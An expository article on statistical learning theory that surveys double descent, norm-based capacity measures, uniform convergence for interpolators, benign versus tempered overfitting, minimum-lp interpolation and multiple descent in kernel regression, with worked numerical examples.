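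Hastie and colleagues also analyse features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each added feature adds information about those variables, and for natural choices of the model's settings the risk keeps falling as the model grows. The projection still loses length, but mostly in directions that have little effect on predictions.

### Plotting risk against the norm

If the norm causes the peak, one could measure a model's capacity by the norm instead of the number of parameters. *The φ Curve* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for models with random features, such as the Fourier features in the original double-descent experiments. According to *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022), the exact curve is much easier to see in these models than in neural networks.

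Wang and colleagues also study ordinary linear regression, especially in an earlier version of the paper, *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*. They use squared loss with a ridge penalty, or the limit as that penalty goes to zero. Using random-matrix theory, they replace the random norm and test risk with deterministic formulas that are accurate for large samples and models. In one illustration, they use 100 data points with a noise variance of 0.01 and increase the number of random features. For linear regression, they mostly fix the number of features and vary the number of data points.

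In the random-features illustration, the norm and the risk both rise sharply as the number of features approaches 100, and both fall beyond it. Plotted against the norm, risk follows the classical U shape as the norm grows, then returns along a different path as the norm shrinks. Wang and colleagues show that on this return path, with a vanishing penalty, risk is an increasing linear function of the squared norm. Double descent disappears in the sense that there is no second descent as the norm increases.

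The change of axis explains the peak in terms of the norm, but it doesn't make risk a function of the norm. The two branches generally give different risks at the same norm. The earlier version concludes that the overparameterised model always has the lower risk of the two. That fits its calculations and experiments for random features whose importance declines as a power law, but its own formula for linear regression with independent features of equal variance gives the opposite. If N is the squared norm, the limiting excess risk in that case is

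N − r² below the threshold

√((N − r² + s)² + 4r²s) − s above it.

With r² = 4 and s = 1, a squared norm of 5 corresponds to a risk of 1 below the threshold and about 3.5 above it.

By the same formula, the finding that risk rises with the norm past the threshold holds in this setting only when the squared norm exceeds r² − s. Below that value, risk falls as the norm increases, because a model with a smaller norm captures too little of the signal. In the example, risk is lowest at a squared norm of 3, which corresponds to the dip at 200 features in the table above.

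With the best ridge penalty, the relationship between norm and risk reverses. Wang and colleagues find that for independent features of equal variance, the risk is then r² − N, which falls linearly as N grows. The penalty keeps most of the noise out of the weights, so a larger norm means that the model has captured more of the signal.

Wang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Euclidean norm is the best measure of capacity, but they prefer it to two common alternatives, the degrees of freedom of a ridge fit and an effective number of parameters based on variance. Neither alternative uses the labels, so neither can reflect how much of the signal a model misses, and double descent still appears when they plot error against degrees of freedom. The drawback of using the labels is that the norm is known only after training, while the number of parameters is known from the model's design.

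*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) offers another explanation of the second descent. Larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, meaning they can be specified with a shorter description. Compressibility is a different property from a small norm, and a fall in test error past the threshold does not show which of them is responsible.

### Good predictions from a growing norm

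The size of a norm means little by itself because it depends on the units of the features. If every feature becomes ten times larger, weights a tenth as large make the same predictions. To argue that small norms explain good predictions, one therefore has to compare the norm with the scale of the features and the size of the sample.

The traditional way to do this is to show that no predictor in a given set has a test loss far from its training loss, which statisticians call uniform convergence. For linear models the natural set is a norm ball, all weights with norm at most B. A standard measure of how well its members can match random labels, the Rademacher complexity, is at most

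B√(E‖x‖²/n),

where E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of a data point. If this is small, a low training loss guarantees a low test loss for whichever weights in the ball training happens to find.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, gives a case where this reasoning fails. The labels depend on a fixed number of signal features with variance 1, plus noise of variance s. The data also have many "junk" features, which are unrelated to the labels and have tiny variances that add up to a fixed total τ. As the number of junk features goes to infinity, the dot products between different data points' junk parts go to zero, and the squared norm of each junk part goes to τ. In the limit, the junk features therefore add τI to XXᵀ, exactly as a ridge penalty would.

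The minimum-norm interpolator therefore fits the signal features as ridge regression does, and uses the junk features to fit what remains of each label. The junk features contribute almost nothing to the prediction on a new data point. If τ grows more slowly than n, the excess risk tends to zero as n increases, so the interpolator is consistent.

Fitting n leftover errors of variance s through junk features of total variance τ takes weights with a squared norm of about sn/τ. With s = 1 and τ = √n, which is the best rate for prediction, the squared norm grows from about 10 for a hundred data points to 100 for ten thousand and 1,000 for a million. The predictions improve steadily even though the norm, which is finite for each dataset, grows without bound, so good prediction does not require a bounded norm.

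A bound over the norm ball cannot explain the success either. Substituting these values into the Rademacher complexity gives about √s, which does not shrink as n grows. Zhou and colleagues prove the stronger result that the largest gap between training and test loss in the ball goes to infinity. Some weights in the ball point in a direction where the sample variance of the features differs from the true variance. This difference shrinks roughly in proportion to √(τ/n), but in the loss it is multiplied by the squared norm, which grows in proportion to n/τ.

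Using a smaller set of weights does not solve the problem if the bound limits the gap in both directions. Suppose there is no signal and we flip the sign of every junk feature in the training data. The flipped dataset is just as likely as the original. Weights that fit it exactly predict −y on the original data, so their loss there is about 4s, although their test loss is close to the minimum of s. Any set that contains the typical results of training therefore includes weights with a gap of about 3s. Zhou and colleagues extend this to models with signal and to many other ways of choosing an exact fit. They also point out that these weights have a high training loss and a low test loss, which is not much of a concern.

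### A bound for exact fits only

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to consider only weights in the ball that fit the training data exactly. The set then depends on the sample, as it does in some of the oldest results in learning theory. Earlier bounds of this type limit the test loss to a multiple of

B²ξ/n,

where ξ is an upper limit on the squared length of the data points, but with constants and logarithmic factors that make them too loose here. In the junk-features setting B²E‖x‖²/n tends to s, the lowest achievable test loss, so a bound proves consistency only if its leading constant is exactly 1.

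Zhou and colleagues prove such a bound for their setting. The B² in the bound also explains the factor α² in their result for exact fits whose norm is up to α times the minimum, since multiplying B by α multiplies B² by α². A low norm accounts for good prediction here, provided one compares only exact fits and measures the norm against n/E‖x‖².

In the pure-noise example with Gaussian features, the same ratio is, on average, nearly equal to the test loss. There E‖x‖² = d, so the expected value of ‖ŵ‖²E‖x‖²/n is s · d/(d − n − 1). The expected test loss, including the noise in the new labels, is s · (d − 1)/(d − n − 1). For 100 data points and s = 1, the ratio and the test loss are 12.2 and 12.1 at 110 features, 2.02 and 2.01 at 200, and both about 1.11 at 1,000. They agree less closely when there is a signal. With r² = 4 and 200 features, the ratio is about 6.0 and the test loss about 4.0.

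In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro extended the approach to Gaussian data with more general covariances. They bounded the test loss of every exact fit in a chosen set, and used that bound to recover known consistency results for the minimum-norm interpolator. They also applied it to exact fits that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of the Euclidean norm. These results answer the objection that uniform convergence can never explain an exact fit to noisy labels, but only for data that meet their assumptions.

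### Kernel machines with noisy labels

The earlier objection came from kernel machines. A kernel machine does linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features defined implicitly by a similarity function K(x, z) between inputs. Its minimum-norm exact fit has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between the training points. This is the earlier formula with K in place of XXᵀ.

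For the widely used Gaussian kernel, Belkin, Ma and Mandal prove that fitting noisy labels takes an enormous norm. Suppose that the inputs have q dimensions and no classifier could predict every label. Consider any function that classifies all n training points correctly and has at least a fixed margin on a fixed share of them. With high probability its norm exceeds

A exp(Bn^(1/q))

for some positive constants A and B. The reason is that a ball of radius R in this function space can fit arbitrary labels only on a number of points that grows like the q-th power of log R. Fitting noise requires that number to keep pace with n, so R must grow almost exponentially. Most existing bounds on the gap between training and test loss increase as a power of the norm and therefore become useless.

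Belkin, Ma and Mandal compared the norm with the test error directly. In one experiment, they used two well-separated classes that differ in the first of 50 input dimensions. They trained one classifier only until it made no training errors, and calculated another that matched every label exactly. The exact fit had a larger norm, but the two performed identically. Adding 1 per cent label noise raised the norms more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at the optimal 1 per cent. With 10 per cent noise, both classifiers were slightly worse than optimal.

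Belkin, Ma and Mandal repeated the test on MNIST digits, where labels are nearly always clear, and on TIMIT, a speech dataset with much more ambiguous labels. On MNIST even 1 per cent added noise increased the norm significantly, whereas on TIMIT 10 per cent made only a marginal difference. In both cases the test error rose gradually, about as it would for an optimal classifier. They concluded that the norm had little connection with performance. In a 2019 talk quoted by Zhou and colleagues, Belkin said there was "no reason" why bounds tight enough to explain interpolation should exist.

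The bound for exact fits does not obviously overcome this objection. With the Gaussian kernel, every point has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its squared length in the feature space is 1 and the relevant ratio is ‖f‖²/n. By the theorem, this ratio also grows without limit when the labels are noisy, but the growth it gives for 50 input dimensions is extremely slow. Between a thousand and a million data points, n^(1/50) rises only from 1.15 to 1.32. The measured norms are better evidence at realistic sample sizes, but they are uncertain for the exact fits, which are numerically delicate to compute. Belkin, Ma and Mandal treat their reported values for these fits as lower limits.

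The noisy-label experiments also count classification errors, whereas the bounds for exact fits concern squared loss. A minimum-norm solution can predict classes well but numerical values badly, so a large bound on its squared loss could be accurate even if the classifier makes hardly any avoidable mistakes.

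## Harmless interpolation: when fitting noise costs little

The minimum-norm interpolator is one of infinitely many exact fits. When it predicts badly, another exact fit to the same noisy labels may predict well. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) used the ideal interpolator, the exact fit with the lowest test loss, as their benchmark. Computing it requires knowing the true weights, but no method that reproduces the labels can have lower excess risk.

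### The least that fitting noise can cost

As before, the labels are y = Xw* + e, where the noise e has variance s, and d is larger than n. The features have mean 0, but they may now be correlated and have different variances. Their covariance matrix Σ must be invertible. The excess risk of weights w is ‖Σ^(1/2)(w − w*)‖².

An exact fit satisfies X(w − w*) = e. Write v = Σ^(1/2)(w − w*) and Z = XΣ^(−1/2). The condition becomes Zv = e, and the excess risk becomes ‖v‖². The ideal interpolator therefore corresponds to the smallest v that fits the noise, and the minimum-norm formula gives

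lowest excess risk = eᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹e.

The signal w* does not appear in this expression, so the extra error comes from the noise alone. Z contains the "whitened" features, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the original features are Gaussian, the whitened ones are independent standard Gaussians whatever Σ is, and the expected extra error is the quantity calculated earlier for pure noise, s · n/(d − n − 1). With 100 data points, 10,000 features and s = 1, it is about 0.01.

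When d is much larger than n, fitting noise adds roughly s · n/d to the test error. If d is always ten times n, the added error tends to s/9, and more data do not reduce it further. Fitting noise becomes harmless only if the number of features grows faster than the number of data points, for instance as n².

Muthukumar and colleagues prove the lower bound, of order sn/d, for whitened feature vectors that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are at least as light as some Gaussian's. For feature vectors that merely have bounded length, the bound is weaker by a factor of ln n. They prove a matching upper bound only for Gaussian features and for independent sub-Gaussian ones. Features computed from a few underlying measurements, such as powers of one variable, are not independent, so that guarantee does not cover them. (The bounds as printed include an extra s, which the paper's definition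 of test error has already subtracted.)

### How the minimum-norm solution loses the signal

Waves sampled at regular intervals show why extra features absorb noise. Suppose we sample at n evenly spaced points x between 0 and 1, and the features are complex waves with integer frequencies from 0 to d − 1. The waves of frequency k, k + n, k + 2n and so on have the same values at these points, and signal engineers call them aliases. If d = mn, the features fall into n groups of m aliases each.

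To fit the noise, the weights in each group must add up to some number c. The minimum-norm solution gives each of the m aliases a weight of c/m, so the squared weights add up to |c|²/m, compared with |c|² for a single wave. Between the sampled points, the aliases take different values and largely cancel. Over all n groups, fitting the noise adds an expected s · n/d to the test error, the same order as for the ideal interpolator.

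The minimum-norm solution treats the signal in the same way. Suppose the true function is the constant 1, which is the wave of frequency 0. With m = 5, the solution gives this wave and each of its four aliases a weight of 0.2. Without noise, the excess risk is 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8. In general it is 1 − n/d, as for independent Gaussian features. Muthukumar and colleagues call the loss of weight on the true feature "signal bleed" and the spurious weight on the other features "contamination".

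Giving the features different variances can prevent this. If the aliases in a group have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the minimum-norm solution divides the group's total weight in proportion to those variances. Suppose that the true wave has variance 1 and a hundred aliases have variance 0.001 each. The true wave then keeps 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of its weight, and the excess risk without noise is about 0.008. With equal variances it would be 0.99. (The paper's printed formula for contamination contains the variances where these weights give their squares.)

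The favoured waves also pass on almost all the noise in their groups. If k of the n groups contain a favoured wave, the noise adds at most about s(k/n + n/d) to the error. So the minimum-norm solution needs a few favoured directions that contain nearly all of the signal, and many other directions to spread the noise across.

Sometimes the data have such a direction without anyone designing it. In one of the paper's examples, every feature has mean 1 and variance 0.01, and the labels are the constant 1 plus noise. Giving each of d features a weight of 1/d predicts 1 with an error variance of 0.01/d. Because the features are all noisy copies of the signal, the minimum-norm solution shows a clear double descent with just ten data points.

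### Sparse solutions fit noise with too few features

If only k of the d true weights are nonzero, methods that look for sparse solutions, such as basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit, can recover them. Basis pursuit picks the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds features one at a time until it fits every label. Both usually produce exactly n nonzero weights.

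That suits a sparse signal but not the noise. Suppose the true weights are all zero and n independent Gaussian features, chosen in advance, are used to fit the noise. The largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ for those features is about 4n, and the squared length of the noise is about sn, so the excess risk is at least about s/4. Choosing the n features from a pool of d can raise that eigenvalue by at most a factor of order ln(d/n). Muthukumar and colleagues deduce that the excess risk is at least of order s/ln(d/n). Their theorem holds for Gaussian and sub-Gaussian features, and for any method that always uses n features to explain a fixed share of the labels' squared length.

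The rate n/d falls much faster than 1/ln(d/n). Going from 100 features per data point to 10,000 cuts n/d from 0.01 to 0.0001, but only halves 1/ln(d/n), from 0.22 to 0.11. The logarithmic rate would fall faster if d grew exponentially with n, but then no method could reliably recover even a sparse signal from noiseless data.

### A two-step hybrid

Since the signal and the noise need opposite treatment, Muthukumar and colleagues fit them separately:

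1. Estimate the weights with a sparse method that does not have to fit the labels exactly.
2. Compute what remains of each label, and fit it exactly with the smallest possible change in the weights, measured by the Euclidean norm.

For independent Gaussian features and a good enough sparse method, the excess risk is at most a constant times

s · (k/n) ln(d/k) + s · n/d.

The first term is the best possible rate for estimating k unknown weights, with or without interpolation, and the second is the error added by fitting the noise. No interpolator can improve on this sum by more than a constant factor across all sparse signals. Some methods for step 1 require knowing the noise variance, but the square-root lasso, a penalised regression method, achieves nearly the same rate without it.

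With more features, fitting the noise adds less error, but the signal is harder to find. If both constants were 1, the sum of the two error terms would be smallest at d = n²/k.

The paper's main simulation used 5,000 data points, independent standard Gaussian features and 500 nonzero true weights, with noise variances of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1. As the number of features grew, the minimum-norm solution became no better than predicting zero. At 30,000 features, it kept on average a sixth of each true weight. Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit did far better, but their excess risk stayed above the ideal interpolator's, by a gap that depended on the noise. The hybrids closely followed the ideal interpolator at all three noise levels.

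These results don't make interpolation a good choice in practice. The sparse estimate from step 1 is already a usable predictor, and Muthukumar and colleagues call the extra step "rather artificial and unnecessary". They conclude that removing the noise is always better than fitting it, but that the difference can be as small as order sn/d.

Ridge regression can be understood in the same way, because it is equivalent to a minimum-norm exact fit with n additional features, one for each training point, that are zero on all new data. These features absorb noise without contaminating any prediction, but they cannot prevent the loss of signal.

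### Every one of these solutions is finite

Muthukumar and colleagues assume that X has full row rank, so some finite set of weights fits any labels exactly. The minimum-norm solution, the sparse solutions, the hybrid and the ideal interpolator all have finite weights and zero training loss. Having finite weights therefore cannot explain why some of them predict well and others badly.

The size of the norm does not separate them either. Take the earlier example of 100 data points, 1,000 independent Gaussian features, a signal of r² = 4 and a noise variance of 1:

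| Exact fit | Expected squared norm | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.51 | 3.71 |
| Ideal interpolator | 4.11 | 0.11 |

The ideal interpolator has eight times the squared norm because it keeps the whole signal. But a large norm is not an advantage in itself, because adding a vector of length 10 from the null space of X to the ideal interpolator leaves the training loss at zero and raises the excess risk by 100.

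What matters is how an exact fit distributes the noise across features, and whether it leaves the signal in place.

### Effective ranks

For the minimum-norm interpolator, the variances of the features largely determine this distribution. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, express the condition through the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along uncorrelated directions. They define two effective ranks for the directions after the k-th:

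r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

If m equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks are m. If one remaining eigenvalue dwarfs the rest, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. The first k* directions are the favoured ones, and the noise adds an excess risk of

s · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

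up to constant factors in both directions. This has the same form as the cost in the wave example, with R_{k*} in place of the number of features.

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices with largest eigenvalue 1 benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all tend to zero as n grows. The condition on r₀ keeps the total variance small compared with the sample size, which protects the signal.

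Their theorem assumes that the features have mean 0 and are linear combinations of independent sub-Gaussian variables. The expected label must be a linear function of the features. The noise must be sub-Gaussian with a variance above some positive minimum, and a rank condition ensures that an exact fit exists. The data may have infinitely many dimensions.

The eigenvalues λ_k = 1/(k ln²(k + 1)) satisfy the condition. For them, r_k is roughly k ln k, and both k*/n and n/R_{k*} shrink like 1/ln n. This is slow, since 1/ln n only falls from 0.07 at a million data points to 0.06 at ten million. The condition fails for λ_k = 1/k², where r_k is roughly k, so k* grows in proportion to n and the excess risk never falls below a fixed share of the noise variance.

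With a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, benign spectra are rare. Among eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign. These eigenvalues decay almost as slowly as they can while still having a finite sum.

Interpolation can be benign for a much wider range of eigenvalue patterns when the dimension is finite but grows with n. Suppose the eigenvalues fall exponentially and each of p directions also has a small extra variance ε. Interpolation is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total extra variance εp grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small relative to n. For example, p = n² and εp = √n satisfy this condition. The earlier design with many junk features works for the same reason.

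### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A method that fails to be benign need not be useless. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their expected test performance as the number of data points goes to infinity:

| | Regression: test loss tends to | Classification with K classes: test error tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest achievable value | The lowest achievable value |
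| Tempered | A higher but finite value | A higher value, but below 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | Infinity | 1 − 1/K, the same as random guessing |

With independent Gaussian features and d = 2n, the smallest excess test error that any exact fit can have tends to s, so no exact fit can be benign. At d = n², the ideal interpolator is benign, but the minimum-norm interpolator loses nearly all of the signal and is tempered. Regression exactly at the double-descent peak is catastrophic.

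In their most precise result, Mallinar and colleagues find that the excess risk of minimum-norm kernel regression tends to (α − 1)s when the eigenvalues decay as k^(−α), with α > 1. For the spectrum 1/k², which failed the test of Bartlett and colleagues, the test loss is therefore twice the lowest achievable. The excess risk goes to zero as α approaches 1, which is consistent with Bartlett and colleagues finding the benign spectra there. The calculation treats the kernel's features as Gaussian and relies on formulas for the expected test loss that others had derived with methods from statistical physics.

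Two widely studied kernels have power-law spectra and are therefore tempered: the Laplace kernel and the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime. Their excess risk shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the input dimension, so in high dimensions it can be hard to tell from zero.

Regression with the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic under natural assumptions. This result concerns squared loss in the limit of infinite data, so it is consistent with the good results of the kernel classifiers described earlier, which were measured by classification error on finite samples.

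Mallinar and colleagues also trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, after flipping some of the training labels. When they trained it until it fit every label, test error rose with the share of flipped labels. Larger training sets did not remove the effect, and the error seemed to level off well above the optimum. They conclude that standard networks trained to interpolation are tempered, and that networks stopped early are benign. An experiment with finite samples cannot establish the limit, but this one is good evidence that benign overfitting does not describe ordinary image classifiers.

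Most results on benign overfitting in linear regression apply when the dimension grows faster than the dataset. Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and add data, which is closer to collecting more examples for the same problem.

### Other norms and non-Gaussian data

Gradient descent leads to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods favour other norms. In various settings, Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, selects the exact fit whose largest absolute weight is smallest. Both norms belong to the ℓp family, (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 gives the sum of absolute weights, p = 2 the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ the largest absolute weight.

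No general formula exists for the solution when p is not 2. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* gives conditions for any norm, using effective ranks adapted to that norm, but only for Gaussian data. Several 2026 papers remove that restriction.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that minimum-ℓp interpolation can be benign for every p above 1, including p = ∞. Their theorem for these norms assumes independent features and noise, all sub-Gaussian with mean 0. It also assumes that the signal uses only a small set of features and that the other m features have a common variance v.

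The proof considers the norm needed to fit z, the part of the labels that the signal features leave over. With enough other features, the smallest ℓp norm of weights that fit z is nearly proportional to its Euclidean length ‖z‖, whatever p is. Minimising the total norm therefore amounts to choosing the signal weights by least squares and spreading the remaining noise over the other features.

For a fixed number of signal features, and up to logarithmic factors, the theorem requires v·m^(2/q) to be much smaller than n, and n to be much smaller than both m and m^(2/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At p = 2 these conditions match those of Bartlett and colleagues. As p falls towards 1, the required number of features m grows quickly, to more than n² at p = 4/3 and more than n^5.5 at p = 1.1.

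These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, study features that all have the same variance, a case the theorem of Barzilai and Shamir does not cover for p below 2. They assume that the features are independent, identically distributed, symmetric and sub-Gaussian, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the signal has a bounded number of nonzero weights. Their bounds hold for p from just above 1 up to 2 and extend an earlier result for Gaussian features. With p = 4/3 and d = n^1.5, the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, even though d is well below n².

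Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, allow heavier tails and unequal variances. For p between 1 and 2, they require independent features with finite moments of order slightly above 2q, and noise with a finite fourth moment. Their condition on the noise replaces R_k with

(Σ λ_j^(q/2))² / Σ λ_j^q,

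where the sums run over the features outside the favoured set. At p = 2, this is exactly the effective rank R_k. The signal must also lie almost entirely in the favoured set, and the sample must not be too large for the remaining features to absorb its noise.

They also describe an earlier result by Donhauser and co-workers that connects these norms to the two ways of failing. For Gaussian features, one nonzero true weight and d = n², the minimum-ℓ1 solution has an excess risk of order s/ln n. Using a p slightly above 1 that moves towards 1 very slowly as d grows reduces this to about s/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Such a norm still favours sparse solutions enough to keep the signal but spreads the noise over many more features, which gives most of the benefit of the two-step hybrid in a single step.

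At p = 1, whether interpolation is harmless can depend on the distribution of the features. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) gives a new geometric proof that the minimum-ℓ1 solution is benign for independent standard Gaussian features and Gaussian noise. With a noise variance of 1, the excess risk is close to 1/ln(d/n). The result assumes that the signal is sparse and that the dimension d is at least n times some power of ln n and at most exp(n^c), for a constant c below 1/6.

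Barzilai and Shamir show that this can fail when each feature takes only two values. In their example, one feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every other feature is +a or −a for some a below 1. All the true weights are zero, and d is larger than 2n · 2ⁿ. For a suitably chosen sub-Gaussian noise distribution, the excess risk is at least s(ln n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With Gaussian features of the same variances and the same d, overfitting would be benign.

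This happens because, with so many features taking the values ±a, every pattern of n signs is likely to appear as some feature's values on the training data. Any leftover vector whose largest entry has size M is M times a weighted average of such patterns, so fitting it takes a total absolute weight of M/a. The minimum-ℓ1 solution therefore sets the weight on the remaining feature mainly to reduce the largest leftover, and a few extreme labels can determine that weight. With Gaussian features, the total absolute weight needed depends instead on the Euclidean length of the leftover vector, which averages over all the labels.

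This example needs far more features than any real dataset has. With only 20 data points it requires about 42 million, and the lower bound is then a third of the noise variance. The dimension d is also outside the range that Kur and Pathak study. They say that their method gives only a constant bound for sub-Gaussian features, so neither paper settles whether two-valued features are benign at, say, d = n².

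An illustration by Barzilai and Shamir suggests that the ℓ1 norm can do badly at ordinary sizes too. They fitted 75 noisy labels with 2,000 cosine features of a single variable, scaling down the higher-frequency features more. The minimum-ℓ1 solution was clearly worse than the solutions for p = 2 and p = ∞. However, the theorem does not apply here, because features that all depend on the same variable are not independent.

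## Multiple descent: several peaks in the test error of kernel regression

The test error of a kernel machine with infinitely many features can have several peaks, even though the machine can fit any labels exactly at any sample size and so has no interpolation threshold where the error could peak. Harmless interpolation needs a few favoured directions for the signal and many others to absorb the noise, and for some common kernels the number of each changes in steps as the dataset grows.

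### Kernels and the norm of a function

A kernel machine's kernel, k(x, z), is a similarity function equal to the dot product of the feature vectors of inputs x and z. For a single input variable, the kernel e^(xz) is the sum of (xz)^i/i! over i = 0, 1, 2, ..., so its features are x^i/√(i!).

Functions in the kernel's space are weighted sums of these features, and the norm of a function is the Euclidean norm of its weights. For the kernel e^(xz), the squared norm is 1 for the function x, 6 for x³ and 120 for x⁵, so the norm grows quickly with the power. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) treats the norm as a measure of smoothness and the minimum-norm exact fit as the smoothest function through the data.

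That fit has a closed form,

f̂(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y,

where K is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs, and k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each of them. So f̂ is a weighted sum of only n functions, one per training input, even when there are infinitely many features. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) gives the general name for such results, representer theorems. For a single training input x = 1 with label 1, the kernel e^(xz) gives f̂(x) = e^(x−1), whose squared norm is 1/e, or about 0.37. The constant function 1 also fits this point, but its squared norm is 1.

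Kernel regression can predict well even when it fits the training data exactly. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) used squared loss and a Gaussian kernel to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits, with about 10,000 training images per pair. They tried ridge penalties of 0, 0.1 and 1. A penalty of zero, which gives an exact fit, had the lowest test loss for all 45 pairs.

They explain this by the curvature of the kernel. Consider kernels of the form h(x·z/d), where d is now the number of input variables, which is much smaller than the number of features. If d is comparable to n and the inputs are suitably random, K is close to the matrix of a linear model plus γI, with

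γ = h(t) − h(0) − t·h′(0),

where t is the average squared size of an input variable. The term γI has the same effect as a ridge penalty, although nobody added one. For h(u) = e^u and t = 1, γ is about 0.72. For a linear kernel it is zero.

### Why the error bound has several peaks

*On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry* (Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai, 2020) extended this analysis to datasets much larger than the number of input variables, with d = n^α for some α between 0 and 1. The kernel is again h(x·z/d), where h is a power series with nonnegative coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂, …. The input variables are independent draws from one sub-Gaussian distribution with mean 0, which we can scale to have variance 1. The label noise has variance at most s.

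The degree-i part of this kernel is aᵢ(x·z/d)^i. Its features are products of i input variables, such as x₁x₂ for degree 2. There are about d^i/i! of them, and each has variance of order 1/d^i. The total variance is therefore similar for every degree with a positive coefficient, but at higher degrees it is spread over many more features.

Suppose that n lies between d^ι and d^(ι+1) for some whole number ι. There are then enough data to estimate the weights of all features up to degree ι, but not those of degree ι + 1. Liang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the part of the excess risk caused by label noise, called the variance, is at most

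C·s·(d^ι/n + n/d^(ι+1)).

The constant C depends on the kernel, the degree and the input distribution, but not on n or d. The theorem requires n to exceed d^ι by a factor of order ln d. It also requires positive coefficients a₁ to a_ι and at least one positive coefficient of degree 2ι + 3 or higher.

The first term is the error from estimating about d^ι weights from n noisy labels, as in ordinary regression. In the proof, it comes from a lower bound on the eigenvalues of K, which are at least of order n/d^i on the polynomials of degree at most i. The squares of a new input's degree-i similarities to the training inputs add up to about n/d^i. Multiplying this sum by the square of the inverse eigenvalue, (d^i/n)², gives d^i/n, which is largest at i = ι.

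The second term comes from the higher degrees. For two independent inputs, x·z/d is typically about 1/√d, so its (ι + 1)-th power is about d^(−(ι+1)/2). The squares of n such similarities add up to about n/d^(ι+1). An input's similarity to itself does not shrink like this, so the high-degree part of K is close to a multiple of the identity. Like the junk features in the earlier linear example, the high-degree features fit the noise with little effect on new predictions.

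The formula of Bartlett and colleagues for linear regression has the same trade-off. Here there are about d^ι favoured directions, and the rest have an effective rank of order d^(ι+1). Substituting these numbers into their formula gives the same expression, but their theorem does not apply directly because products of input variables are not linear combinations of independent variables.

The sum in brackets is about 1 whenever n is close to a whole power of d. It is smallest at n = d^(ι+1/2), where it equals 2/√d. *Deep learning* (2021) explains this pattern. At a peak there are too few data to estimate the d^ι directions reliably. More data reduce that error, but then directions of the next degree appear, and there are too few data to estimate those. A kernel that stops at degree ι has no later peaks, which is why linear regression has only one.

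The bound on the bias, the rest of the excess risk, has the same shape but needs the strong assumption that the target function is an average of k(x, z)ρ(z) over inputs z, where ρ has a bounded fourth moment. This averaging shrinks the degree-i part of ρ by a factor of order d^i, so the target becomes nearly constant as d grows. The variance bound does not depend on the target and is more informative.

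Liang and colleagues also extend their result to the kernels that describe very wide neural networks in the lazy regime. The bound is the same except for a factor of ln d in the second term.

### An example with 5,000 data points

For n = 5,000, the bound has peaks near d = 5,000 (n), 71 (n^(1/2)) and 17 (n^(1/3)), and valleys near d = 292 (n^(2/3)) and 30 (n^(2/5)). The table leaves out the factor C·s.

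| Input variables d | Degree ι | d^ι/n | n/d^(ι+1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 292 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| 71 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.992 | 1.006 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.365 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.058 | 1.018 | 1.076 |

The first row extrapolates the theorem slightly, because n does not exceed d there. The valleys get shallower as d falls. Rakhlin and Zhai proved in 2018 that, at fixed d, overfitting with the Laplace kernel is at best tempered, even if the kernel's width is adapted to the data.

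Liang and colleagues tested the prediction by calculating the variance of the minimum-norm fit for n = 5,000 and a range of d. They plotted the variance against log d and report several peaks where the theory predicts them. They do not name the kernel or the input distribution they used. They also leave out the bias, on the grounds that the variance determines the shape of the curve when the noise is large enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the peaks exist, but weaker evidence of their size in the total test error.

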